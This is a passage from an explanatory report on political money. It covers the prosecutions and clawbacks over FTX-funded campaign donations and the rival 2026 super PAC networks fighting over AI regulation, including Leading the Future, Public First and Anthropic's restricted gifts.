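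The defence also questioned the "last in, first out" method of tracing, which assumes that the newest money in an account is the first to leave. If an account holds $10 million of trading profits, a customer deposits $1 million, and $1 million then goes to a campaign, the donation counts as the customer's money under this method. It would count as trading profits if the oldest money were assumed to leave first.

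That is a fair objection to the tracing of any single gift. It matters less for the total, because Alameda owed FTX's customers billions of dollars and every gift left it with less money to repay them.

### Why Bankman-Fried never stood trial for campaign finance offences

The original indictment of December 2022 included a count of conspiring to break campaign finance law. Bankman-Fried was then in the Bahamas. Extradition treaties usually allow a country to try a person only for the offences for which that person was extradited. Bankman-Fried had agreed to extradition on the campaign finance count, but the Bahamian government later told the United States that it had not extradited him on it. Prosecutors said this was the only reason they couldn't take the count to trial.

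Prosecutors still used the campaign finance evidence. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, ruled that it was directly relevant to the other charges, for instance because it showed why Bankman-Fried took customers' money and how he worked with the other executives. On 2 November 2023 the jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. It never voted on a separate campaign finance count, although Blockworks had reported the August 2023 indictment as a return of those charges.

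At sentencing, Bankman-Fried's lawyers argued that the government had not proved the donation scheme and that the judge had wrongly excluded their expert on large-scale political giving. Prosecutors answered that a judge at sentencing may consider any conduct that was more likely than not to have happened, a lower standard than a jury applies. They pointed to Singh's testimony, the chat, the bank records and a spreadsheet that tracked gifts in all three men's names. General testimony about how big donors behave would not have rebutted this evidence.

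Prosecutors asked for 40 to 50 years. In March 2024 Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. Because he faced so many other charges, it is impossible to say how much the donations added to the sentence.

Bankman-Fried asked for a new trial in February 2026, in a motion his mother filed for him. The government called it an attempt to reargue what the jury had decided, according to the newsletter writer Molly White, and the court denied the motion. On 12 June a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). The appeals court also upheld the forfeiture order, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon that same week.

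### Singh, Salame and Bond

Singh pleaded guilty to fraud and campaign finance offences and testified against Bankman-Fried. The Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Nishad Singh Testimony & Transcripts* notes that the jury could consider Singh's deal with prosecutors when judging his honesty. In October 2024 Kaplan sentenced Singh to time served and three years of supervised release.

Salame did not cooperate in this way and received a much harsher sentence. In September 2023 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful political contributions and to running an unlicensed money transmitting business. Prosecutors asked for five to seven years, and Kaplan gave him seven and a half. He also had to forfeit more than $6 million and pay more than $5 million in restitution, according to the prosecutors' announcement, *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*. Prosecutors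 accepted that Salame had not known at the time that Bankman-Fried was stealing customers' deposits, but the gifts were still illegal because he knew they weren't really his.

The fourth case is against Michelle Bond, a crypto lobbyist who ran for Congress as a Republican in New York in 2022 and was Salame's girlfriend at the time. Prosecutors charged her in August 2024, alleging that she and Salame arranged a sham $400,000 consulting agreement and that she used the money to fund her campaign, as Schwartz (2024) reported in *Campaign finance charges against girlfriend of FTX exec show political fallout*.

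The memorandum on Salame had already described payments of this sort to an unnamed "close associate". Salame gave the associate's campaign the legal maximum, then wired hundreds of thousands of dollars to the associate's personal account. The associate passed this money straight to the campaign. More than $200,000 of it arrived after the associate had lost the primary and still had campaign debts.

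Salame argued that he had pleaded guilty on the understanding that prosecutors would not pursue Bond, but they charged her anyway. The two have since married. In September 2026 a judge moved Bond's trial to spring 2027, according to Law360's *FTX Exec's Wife Headed For Spring Campaign Finance Trial*, which described Salame as still in jail. Bond could be the first of the four whose campaign finance charges go to a jury, since Singh and Salame pleaded guilty and Bankman-Fried was never tried on the charge.

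### Who could demand the money back

The FTX estate was one of two parties with a claim on the donations. A bankrupt company's managers can sue to recover payments the company made in the two years before it failed, if it made them to cheat its creditors, or if it was insolvent and got nothing of fair value in return. State laws often let them go back further. A supplier that sold the company computers can usually keep the payment, but a campaign gave nothing in exchange for a donation.

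The estate can pursue recipients even if the money passed through Singh's or Salame's account first, unless those recipients gave something of value for it in good faith.

The other claimant was the federal government. A court can order the forfeiture of money that comes from wire fraud or is used in money laundering, and prosecutors argued that both grounds applied to the donations. Such an order first ends the defendant's rights to the money, and a campaign that believes it has a better claim can then argue its case in court. Prosecutors planned to give whatever they collected to FTX's victims.

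### The demand letters and the response

On 19 December 2022, FTX's bankruptcy estate invited recipients to return their gifts voluntarily, according to NTD. On 5 February 2023, it announced that it was sending recipients confidential letters, according to *FTX sends confidential letters to politicians, tells them to pay back $93M* (Schwartz, 2023). It set a deadline of 28 February. It reserved the right to go to the bankruptcy court after that date and demand interest as well, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Starts to Claw Back $93M in Political Donations to 200 Lawmakers* (2023).

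Some politicians had already given the same amount to charity. The estate warned that it could still demand repayment from anyone who had done this, so a campaign that gave $5,800 to a food bank might have to pay the estate another $5,800.

In March 2023 the Justice Department, with help from the FBI and the US Marshals Service, began sending its own letters to recover the donations. Four Republican House members, Marc Molinaro, Elise Stefanik, Brian Fitzpatrick and Bob Latta, reported handing Bankman-Fried's donations to the Marshals. The three national Democratic party committees had said in December 2022 that they would set aside more than $1 million to return, including $815,000 from the Democratic National Committee.

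By 15 March 2024, according to the sentencing memorandum on Bankman-Fried, the results were as follows:

| Paid to | Recipients who paid | Amount | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 251 | $3,348,957 | $13,342 |
| FTX estate | 8 | $281,356 | $35,170 |
| **Total** | **259** | **$3,630,313** | **$14,017** |

Sixteen months after the bankruptcy, recipients had returned $3.6 million, about 4% of the $93 million the estate had identified, leaving roughly $89 million outstanding. Many recipients had paid, but most of the money had gone to a few large committees. Bankman-Fried's gifts to Protect Our Future and House Majority PAC made up about $33 million of the $39.9 million he reported. Neither committee could have repaid in full by then, because even House Majority PAC, the smaller recipient of the two, had received $6 million from him.

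The estate also had limited reason to try to recover small gifts. Suing hundreds of campaigns for a few thousand dollars each could easily cost more than it brought in. Even the full $93 million would have covered only about 1% of the $8 billion customers had lost.

Much of the money spent on the 2022 primaries was probably never recoverable. Protect Our Future had already spent most of its funds on advertising, so the estate could reclaim little from it. The television stations that ran the advertisements for Flynn had a good defence against repaying the money because they had provided airtime in return.

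## The super PACs that oppose strict AI regulation

The cryptocurrency industry spent more on elections after Bankman-Fried's arrest than before it. For the 2024 elections, it relied mainly on a super PAC called Fairshake, which was funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and two crypto companies the firm had invested in, Coinbase and Ripple Labs, according to The Intercept (2026). *The Shell Game* (Maio) puts Fairshake's spending through 2024 at $193 million. When AI investors set up their own super PAC a year later, they copied Fairshake's strategy and hired its spokesman.

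### Fairshake's strategy

Fairshake raised a very large fund and publicized its size. It spent heavily against a few critics of the crypto industry and gave money to allies and potential allies in both parties. In California it spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a House Democrat who ran for the Senate and lost. In Ohio, crypto groups spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, another Democrat, according to The American Prospect. Brown lost, but he might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day.

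The strategy could work even if the money didn't decide those races. Fairshake's attacks were deterrent spending, which targets one politician to warn others who might take the same position. A group with $100 million can spend $10 million on only ten races. But members of Congress can't be sure which ten, so anyone thinking of sponsoring a strict bill has to consider the risk of being targeted. If the member backs down, the group keeps its $10 million and can use it to threaten someone else. For this to work, legislators must believe that the group will attack and that its donors will refill the fund afterwards.

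Helping both parties matters because an industry that wants to pass or block a law needs votes from whichever party holds the majority. A fund that helped only Republicans would turn Democrats against the industry.

### The launch of Leading the Future

Leading the Future was announced in August 2025 with $100 million. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, listed its backers as Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. It planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, in both state and federal races. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, immediately noted its resemblance to Fairshake.

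Leading the Future and Fairshake had some people in common. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, had been Fairshake's chief spokesman and still advised it. He had also worked for Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader. The other leader, Zac Moffatt, had run Mitt Romney's digital campaign and led Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found the network. Lehane also sat on the board of Coinbase.

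In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea, but senators of both parties opposed it, and the Senate removed the provision on 1 July. Donors who wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, then needed a Congress more willing to pass it.

### Its case for one national law

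Vlasto and Moffatt told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down, keep American workers from benefiting and "erect a patchwork of regulation". They said their network would be "the counterforce". In its launch statement, the network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep the benefits of AI from reaching people. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said the country would "risk ceding the future of AI" with the wrong policies.

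The industry argues that fifty different sets of state rules would slow development and give China an advantage, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). The network also made this argument to voters. An early advertisement against Alex Bores, a New York legislator running in a House primary, warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

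The point about cost is reasonable. A developer usually offers the same AI model in every state, so it has to either meet the strictest state's rule on each issue or maintain several versions. A large company can more easily hire lawyers to handle this than a new one can. This supports having a single national law, but Congress could make that law stricter than any state's current law.

The disagreement is over what Congress would replace the state laws with. The ten-year ban would have replaced them with nothing. Hashim and Irwin write that Leading the Future backed preemption without an equivalent federal standard, which they consider untenable now that voters want regulation. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Vlasto was describing the goal as a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Many supporters of regulation could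 agree with that description and still reject the bill that came with it.

The argument about China depends on how much a given rule would slow American companies. Publishing a safety plan takes a large developer little time, but waiting for a government licence before every release could delay its products by months, so the worry about China is more serious for licensing. The slogan about a patchwork of rules covers both kinds.

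### The donors and the network's arms

Leading the Future has announced much higher fundraising totals than its FEC filings show. It said in February 2026 that it had raised more than $125 million, but its filings showed $50.1 million for 2025, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future raised another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, while the network claimed more than $140 million across all its groups. Reported gifts to the main super PAC therefore totaled about $75 million through March.

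Other counts also suggest that the larger figures include money the super PACs had not received. All the AI-focused PACs together had raised $107 million by August, according to the writer Molly White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). Part of the gap is $25 million that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna pledged but never gave. The rest may be other pledges, or dark money given to the network's nonprofit.

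Almost all of the $75 million came from two sources. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, puts Andreessen Horowitz's share at $50 million and the Brockmans' at $25 million. The other listed backers, including Conway and Lonsdale, can have given only a small fraction of the total. A network like this can raise money very quickly, but it would lose much of its funding if either of its two big donors stopped giving.

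| Group | What it does | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Main super PAC, which collects the large gifts | About $75 million received by March 2026 |
| Think Big | Super PAC that supports Democrats | $10 million from Leading the Future in the second quarter of 2026 |
| American Mission | Super PAC that supports Republicans | $10 million from Leading the Future in the second quarter of 2026 |
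| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit that runs advertisements on issues | Announced $50 million for campaigns in favour of data centres |
| Building the Future | Newer super PAC that promotes data centres | No donations reported by 30 September 2026 |

Think Big and American Mission got their money from the same parent, and having two groups lets the network tailor its messages to each party's voters. Koltai found that Think Big's online advertisement for Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, said he had "fought back against MAGA". American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior".

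Some Democrats doubted that the network was neutral between the parties. It had promised to back candidates from both parties who supported a national framework, but Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* pointed out that many of the network's large donations came from prominent Trump allies. That article was mainly about a separate AI industry campaign that did not claim to be bipartisan.

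Meta set up its own committees and mainly tried to elect state legislators who wouldn't pass AI laws, while Leading the Future hoped Congress would override those laws. Meta put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, a bipartisan super PAC that fights state AI bills. Axios reported in February 2026 that Meta was also putting $65 million into two newer super PACs, Forge the Future for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats. Another Meta committee works only in California.

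### From Leading the Future to Delaware

American Mission spent about $372,000 to air the Gober advertisement before the Texas primary in March 2026, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The advertisement did not mention AI. It came closest with a line about investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". Gober won the nomination.

Voters could have traced the money through FEC reports. American Mission's reports list Leading the Future as a source of funds, and Leading the Future's reports list Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Leading the Future gave $10 million to each of its two affiliates in the second quarter of 2026 and had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

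The super PACs' spending is much harder to trace. A super PAC has to report whom it pays and for what, and its reports would normally list a film-maker, a pollster, a firm that buys airtime and so on. American Mission reported paying nearly all the money it spent to one company, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big reported paying nearly all of its to Lantern Production Consultants. Both companies are registered in Delaware and supposedly provided everything from advertising production to consulting.

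On 5 May 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC. The group had found that Think Big paid Lantern more than $6.4 million, or 96.8% of its spending, and that American Mission paid Summit Ridge more than $4.1 million, or 94.4% of its spending. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began advertising heavily. Their official addresses were mail centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

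Campaign Legal Center argued that these were shell companies, which passed the money on to the established firms that did the work. A committee may hire a contractor that uses subcontractors, but Campaign Legal Center reads the law as barring a committee from using a shell company to keep its suppliers' names out of its reports. The group suggested that the suppliers might be embarrassed to work against AI regulation, or might fear losing business from one party if they were seen helping the other's candidates.

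The payments continued after the complaint. By late October Summit Ridge had received $17.4 million and Lantern $21.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised an investigation by The Intercept. Together they had received $38.7 million, most of what the network had spent in 2026. The Intercept described the total as more than $30 million.

Leading the Future says its practices are legal. Nobody has established that it broke the law, and the FEC does not have enough commissioners to rule on the complaint. The evidence that the companies are shells is strong but circumstantial. Two new firms with no public presence could hardly have supplied polling, production and airtime on this scale by themselves, but only their records would show whom they paid.

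This arrangement hides a super PAC's suppliers but not its donors. The test for illegal coordination depends partly on whether a super PAC and a campaign have shared a consultant, and outsiders can't check that without knowing whom the super PAC hired.

### How the network weakened

Many OpenAI employees disliked having their company associated with a campaign against AI regulation. Brockman had said he gave the money in a personal capacity, but according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan cites, some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In May 2026, Brockman told an interviewer that he didn't agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

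On 1 June OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a blog post on the subject, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026). In the published version the company wrote that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days after it appeared, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. He and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

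Leading the Future had said that the couple would give $50 million in all, and in February it told the New York Times to expect the second $25 million by the end of March. Brockman never paid it. Some reports described him as pulling a donation, which wrongly suggests that he took money back.

His message is good evidence that the protest mattered, since he described the employees' distraction as a problem. The protest may not have been the only reason, because the money was already more than two months late when he wrote, and he had doubts about how the group was spending what it had. In July a group of OpenAI employees went further and promised more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC. The sum was much smaller than Brockman's gift, but it let Guardrails Alliance present OpenAI's own workforce as opponents of the network.

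The public learned of Brockman's decision from the New York Times on 30 September. More bad news followed within two weeks:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the AI industry's political spending had not worked, as Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, reported on 5 October.
- Politico quoted Jay Carney as saying that Ron Conway regretted ever giving to Leading the Future. Carney, once Barack Obama's press secretary, is head of policy at Conway's investment firm SV Angel, according to Clarke (2026), in *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy*.
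- Leading the Future's next FEC report showed no new donations at all between July and September.

Conway's regret had little effect on the network's budget, but he is a major Democratic donor, and the network needed donors like him to show Democrats that it wasn't a Republican project. Hashim and Irwin think the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of recruiting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. Their newsletter, Transformer, is not a neutral source, since its reporting on OpenAI's links to the network had helped to agitate the employees.

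The network also became cautious about where it spent. It had put $7.4 million into general election races by 26 October, according to the Intercept analysis, but only 31% of that went to races that either party could win, all of it for Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quoted Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, who thought that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". By spending on safe seats, the network could back more winners without testing whether its support now hurt candidates.

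Some of the network's spending seems to conflict with its opposition to strict AI regulation. Hashim and Irwin found that it had spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. They counted $28.4 million in total spending by mid-October, including $8.2 million against Bores.

It still had more than $20 million in its accounts by Hashim and Irwin's count, and $34 million by The Intercept's. Having money left before an election isn't in itself a sign of failure, because under Fairshake's strategy the reserve is meant to frighten people without being spent. But a legislator in October 2026 could see that one of the two main donors had stopped giving and that nobody had replaced him. The $34 million was enough for an expensive attack on a few members, but it was less clear who would pay for the next round.

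### The network's own account

In the spring, Moffatt told Fox News Digital that Leading the Future's wins in recent primaries had allowed it to expand into more races, according to Political Bytes (2026). He predicted that its candidates would "help deliver real results". When Bores lost in June, Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing supporters of a national framework. In July, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it had the money to keep building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" in Congress.

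According to these statements, the network was trying to elect many allies to Congress over several elections, as well as punish critics. That would explain some of its spending on safe seats, since a member who wins one with the network's help may vote on AI bills for decades.

The newest plans were to campaign for building data centres, which many communities were trying to keep out. Moore (2026) reported that Build American AI said on 31 August it had $50 million for these campaigns, which would start in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Because Build American AI is a nonprofit, the public may never learn who supplied the money.

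Leading the Future declined to comment on Brockman's decision and did not answer The Intercept's questions about its spending that autumn. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First, gave his own explanation, saying of Leading the Future that "its biggest backers are walking away." Hashim expects the donors who remain to regroup for the 2028 elections with a more partisan plan.

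## The donors and groups that back AI regulation

By the midterms, the groups that back AI regulation had spent more on candidates than Leading the Future and its allies. *The AI factions*, a guide to the politics of AI (Gage, 2026), counts $44.4 million of independent expenditures by super PACs on the pro-regulation side and $27.9 million on the other side, as of 6 November 2026. Leading the Future started three months before its main opponent, the Public First network. The $44.4 million came from several groups, which have different donors and don't all want the same thing.

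### The Public First network

Former members of Congress Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded Public First in November 2025. They aimed to counter the tech industry's $100 million campaign, according to a Daily Caller story excerpted by the Institute for Family Studies. Stewart called for "meaningful oversight" of AI, and Carson wanted to guard against "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity".

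In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Daniel Eth argued that the founding of Public First would help the cause of AI regulation no matter how much the group spent. He reasoned that a fight between two large super PACs over AI would draw attention to the issue and lead more people to vote based on it. Politicians would then have to follow voters, who mostly want regulation, more closely than donors.

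At the centre of the network is the nonprofit Public First Action, which funds three super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Stewart leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*, part of a database of political spending. The third, Public First PAC, is bipartisan and registered with the FEC on 12 December 2025. It mostly passes money to the other two. Koltai added up the transfers in the FEC filings:

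| Super PAC | From Public First Action | From Public First PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | $15.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Defending Our Values | $7.9 million | $0.3 million |
| Public First PAC | $1.0 million | – |
| **Total** | **$24.3 million** | **$4.3 million** |

Adding up what each super PAC received would count the $4.3 million in the last column twice, because Public First PAC had already received that money from elsewhere.

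The busiest period was the second quarter of 2026, before the New York primary. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million in those three months and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, which also received nearly $10 million directly from the nonprofit, Axios reported. Most of Jobs and Democracy's primary spending supported Alex Bores.

In the 14 races that Citation Needed had recorded, the network spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats and $6.5 million supporting Republicans. But $13.2 million of the Democratic total was for Bores, and excluding that, the network spent more than twice as much on Republicans as on Democrats.

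### Anthropic's gifts and their restrictions

Anthropic (2026) announced its first gift of $20 million to Public First Action on 12 February. The company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" flowed to political organisations on the other side. It described the gift as support for public education about AI and for safeguards, and mentioned no limit on how the group could use it. Reporters assumed the money would pay for campaigns, and Bloomberg headlined its article *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

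Two months later, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* corrected this. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had barred the use of its money to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed the restriction before, and Anthropic did so only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law barring government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic's published answer described the gift as educational and did not say whether that law was the reason for the restriction.

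On 21 July Anthropic announced another $20 million. This time it stated the restriction itself and broadened it, so that Public First Action may not use either gift, $40 million in total, to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. The restriction doesn't apply to other donors' gifts to the nonprofit, or to what Anthropic's staff give to the super PACs.

Some later accounts leave this out. Citation Needed describes Public First PAC as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic, and Campaign Legal Center lists the company among donors making "an open effort to elect candidates". If Public First Action has kept to the terms, both descriptions are wrong about Anthropic's own money.

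### What the restriction achieves

A group that receives a restricted gift can still move its other money. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. A new donor then gives $10 million for education only. The nonprofit can use the gift to fund the education it had already planned and move the $10 million it had set aside for that work to elections. The gift all goes to education, as the donor required, but election spending doubles to $20 million.

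If the nonprofit had planned to spend all its money on elections, it would have no education budget for the new gift to replace. The restriction would then work as it appears to, because the gift would pay for education that would not otherwise have happened.

Under tax law, each dollar restricted to education can also let a 501(c)(4) group spend up to 50 cents more of other donors' money on elections. Such a group may not make election work its main activity, which usually means it must spend less than half its money on it. In another invented example, a group has $30 million and wants to spend it all on elections, but may spend just under $15 million. A $20 million gift for education brings its budget to $50 million and raises the limit to just under $25 million.

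Public First Action may not have needed that room for election spending. It had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Anthropic had given $20 million of this and had not yet made its second gift. If the nonprofit spent the other $60 million, the usual reading of the law would let it put almost $30 million of that into elections, more than the $24.3 million it sent the super PACs. Anthropic's money probably helped more by covering education costs that other gifts would have paid for. How much money this freed depends on what the group would have spent on education without Anthropic, and its public filings don't show that.

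Education and election work can also be hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call him about AI safeguards. It did not tell anyone how to vote, so the tax authorities would not necessarily count it as political activity. The group also announced a $15 million project to persuade Republicans and conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Restricted money could pay for a project like this, but outsiders can't tell whose money paid for this one.

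Transformer pointed out that the confusion in the spring had helped the network, because politicians who thought Anthropic would pay for campaigns had reason to believe that someone would defend them if Leading the Future attacked. Transformer suspected that without Anthropic's money the network might be "a paper tiger". The network's super PACs had reported only $3.48 million in spending at that point. Their later spending suggests that Transformer underestimated the other donors.

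### Who paid for the election spending

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First PAC on 4 May. The gift made the news in mid-July, in Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, more than three weeks after the New York primary. Other Anthropic employees gave similar sums, according to Citation Needed:

- Peter Lofgren: $999,900
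- Shauna Kravec: $500,000
- Jan Leike, who leads research on making AI systems behave as intended: $400,000
- Nicholas Joseph: $250,000

Anthropic's staff and one other researcher, who made a small gift, gave the network's super PACs $3.15 million, nearly three quarters of the $4.3 million the PACs had received from donors other than the nonprofit. The largest donor from outside the company was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending and that "the OpenAI/a16z PAC" (Leading the Future) had motivated him in particular. People at Google DeepMind gave $250,000.

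The remaining $24.3 million came to the super PACs from Public First Action, a nonprofit. Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, whose gifts can't be used for elections. About 85% of the money that the three super PACs received from outside therefore came from donors the public can't identify. That share may be slightly lower if the super PACs received more gifts from named donors after June.

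The share is smaller for the network as a whole. Anthropic's July gift brings the $80 million total to more than $100 million. Anthropic gave $40 million of that and the named donors gave about $4 million, so more than half has no public donor. This estimate relies on the group's own fundraising total, which nobody outside the group can check.

Carson said in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had donated, but he gave no names or amounts.

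In April, when the hidden total was still $5.5 million, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the arrangement. Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The article accepted that hidden campaign money and hidden AI risks are different problems, but argued that disclosure lets the public check what powerful organisations are doing in both cases. Cohen, whose own gift is public, said using a nonprofit this way "seems pretty standard". The practice is common in Washington, but the network was asking AI companies to meet a higher standard than the law required without doing so itself.

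Leading the Future criticized its opponents for the secrecy. Before the New York primary, its co-leader Josh Vlasto said that "Anthropic, its investors and the dark-money groups it funds" were spending millions on Bores, according to Fortune (2026). The accusation has some basis, because Anthropic funds the nonprofit behind Bores' largest backer and its staff gave millions to the same network. But it is misleading if it suggests that the company paid for the advertisements. A statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* went further, calling five groups that supported Bores "dark-money super PACs". That description fits Jobs and Democracy, but at least one of the others, Dream NYC, got nearly all its early money from donors it named.

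### The other groups

Dream NYC is a small super PAC that spent only on Bores. It had raised $402,510 by the end of March 2026, including $290,000 from Daniel Ziegler, who works at Anthropic, and $100,000 from Dylan Mavrides of the trading firm Jane Street, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). A watchdog group raised concerns that the PAC was close enough to Bores' campaign to coordinate illegally, but nobody has shown that it did.

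You Can Push Back is the super PAC of Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple. It had spent $1.9 million supporting Bores by 4 June, according to the same tracker. It opposes Leading the Future, which copied Fairshake, a super PAC that Ripple helped to fund. Larsen wants stricter rules than many of his allies do. McCormick (2026) reports in *Chris Larsen* that Larsen called in December for tighter controls on powerful models and an immediate ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

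Guardrails Alliance launched on 18 June, five days before the New York primary. Its founders, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, are progressive organisers, and Blavity quotes Thomas as wanting to stop an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the tech sector. Its funders include the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, and current and former tech workers. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*, reports that the group said it had raised $5 million. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, contrasts this with the more than $100 million behind candidates friendly to the industry.

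At its launch, Guardrails Alliance announced only $250,000 of advertising for Bores, and at the end of June it reported nearly $400,000 in its account. The $5 million may therefore include pledges or money held by its nonprofit arm, Guardrails Action.

Tomorrow Together is the most openly partisan of the four. Its leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris' 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. In October it bought $2.5 million of advertisements against two Republican senators, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). It also opposed four Republican House members.

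### Binding rules or a bad name for industry money

Public First and its closest allies mainly want laws that bind the developers of the most powerful models. In February Anthropic listed the priorities it shared with the network:

- companies must show the public how they are managing risks;
- Congress should create a national framework, and should not override state laws unless it passes stronger safeguards;
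- the United States should restrict exports of AI chips;
- regulation should concentrate on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

By July the company thought transparency was no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine the companies, and slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe.

Public First is closer to Leading the Future on preemption than its advertising might suggest. Public First's Carson told CNBC that if Congress passed a comprehensive federal approach, overriding state laws would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". Leading the Future's Vlasto also wants a national framework. They disagree about how strict a national law must be to justify overriding state laws.

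Laws like these need votes from both parties, especially in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes. Public First therefore looks for Republican allies and spends money to keep them in office. Anthropic had the same reason to stress that the network's leaders came from both parties.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also support safety rules, but Gage puts them in a separate faction, the "AI Populists", who worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. They want AI industry money to be a liability for any candidate who benefits from it. Curi (2026) reports in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* that the group announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had supported. Two were Republicans, Aaron Flint in Montana and Jay Feely in Arizona. The third, Jimmy Gomez of California, was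 a sitting Democrat facing a democratic socialist.

Like Leading the Future, Guardrails Alliance uses spending as a deterrent, but it tries to make legislators afraid of the industry's help rather than its opposition. It can do this cheaply if voters already dislike AI companies. A candidate who gets $500,000 of friendly advertising from Leading the Future may end up worse off if an opponent spends $200,000 telling voters who paid for it. Adam Green, a board member of Guardrails Action, compared the plan to the single torpedo that destroys the Death Star in *Star Wars*.

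Candidates don't control what a super PAC spends on them, so a legislator who favours AI regulation could be attacked for help that nobody asked for. Candidates can disown the money, though, and Axios reported that several advocacy groups wrote to Democrats in April urging them to do so. In October Guardrails Action also asked candidates to commit to safety regulations or face "active, mobilized opposition", according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). That demand is fairer, because candidates decide what they promise.

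The two strategies can conflict. Tomorrow Together wants voters to see Democrats as the party that stands up to the AI industry. The more it succeeds, the harder it will be for Public First to persuade Republicans that AI safeguards are not a Democratic cause.

### How these donors differ from those of 2022

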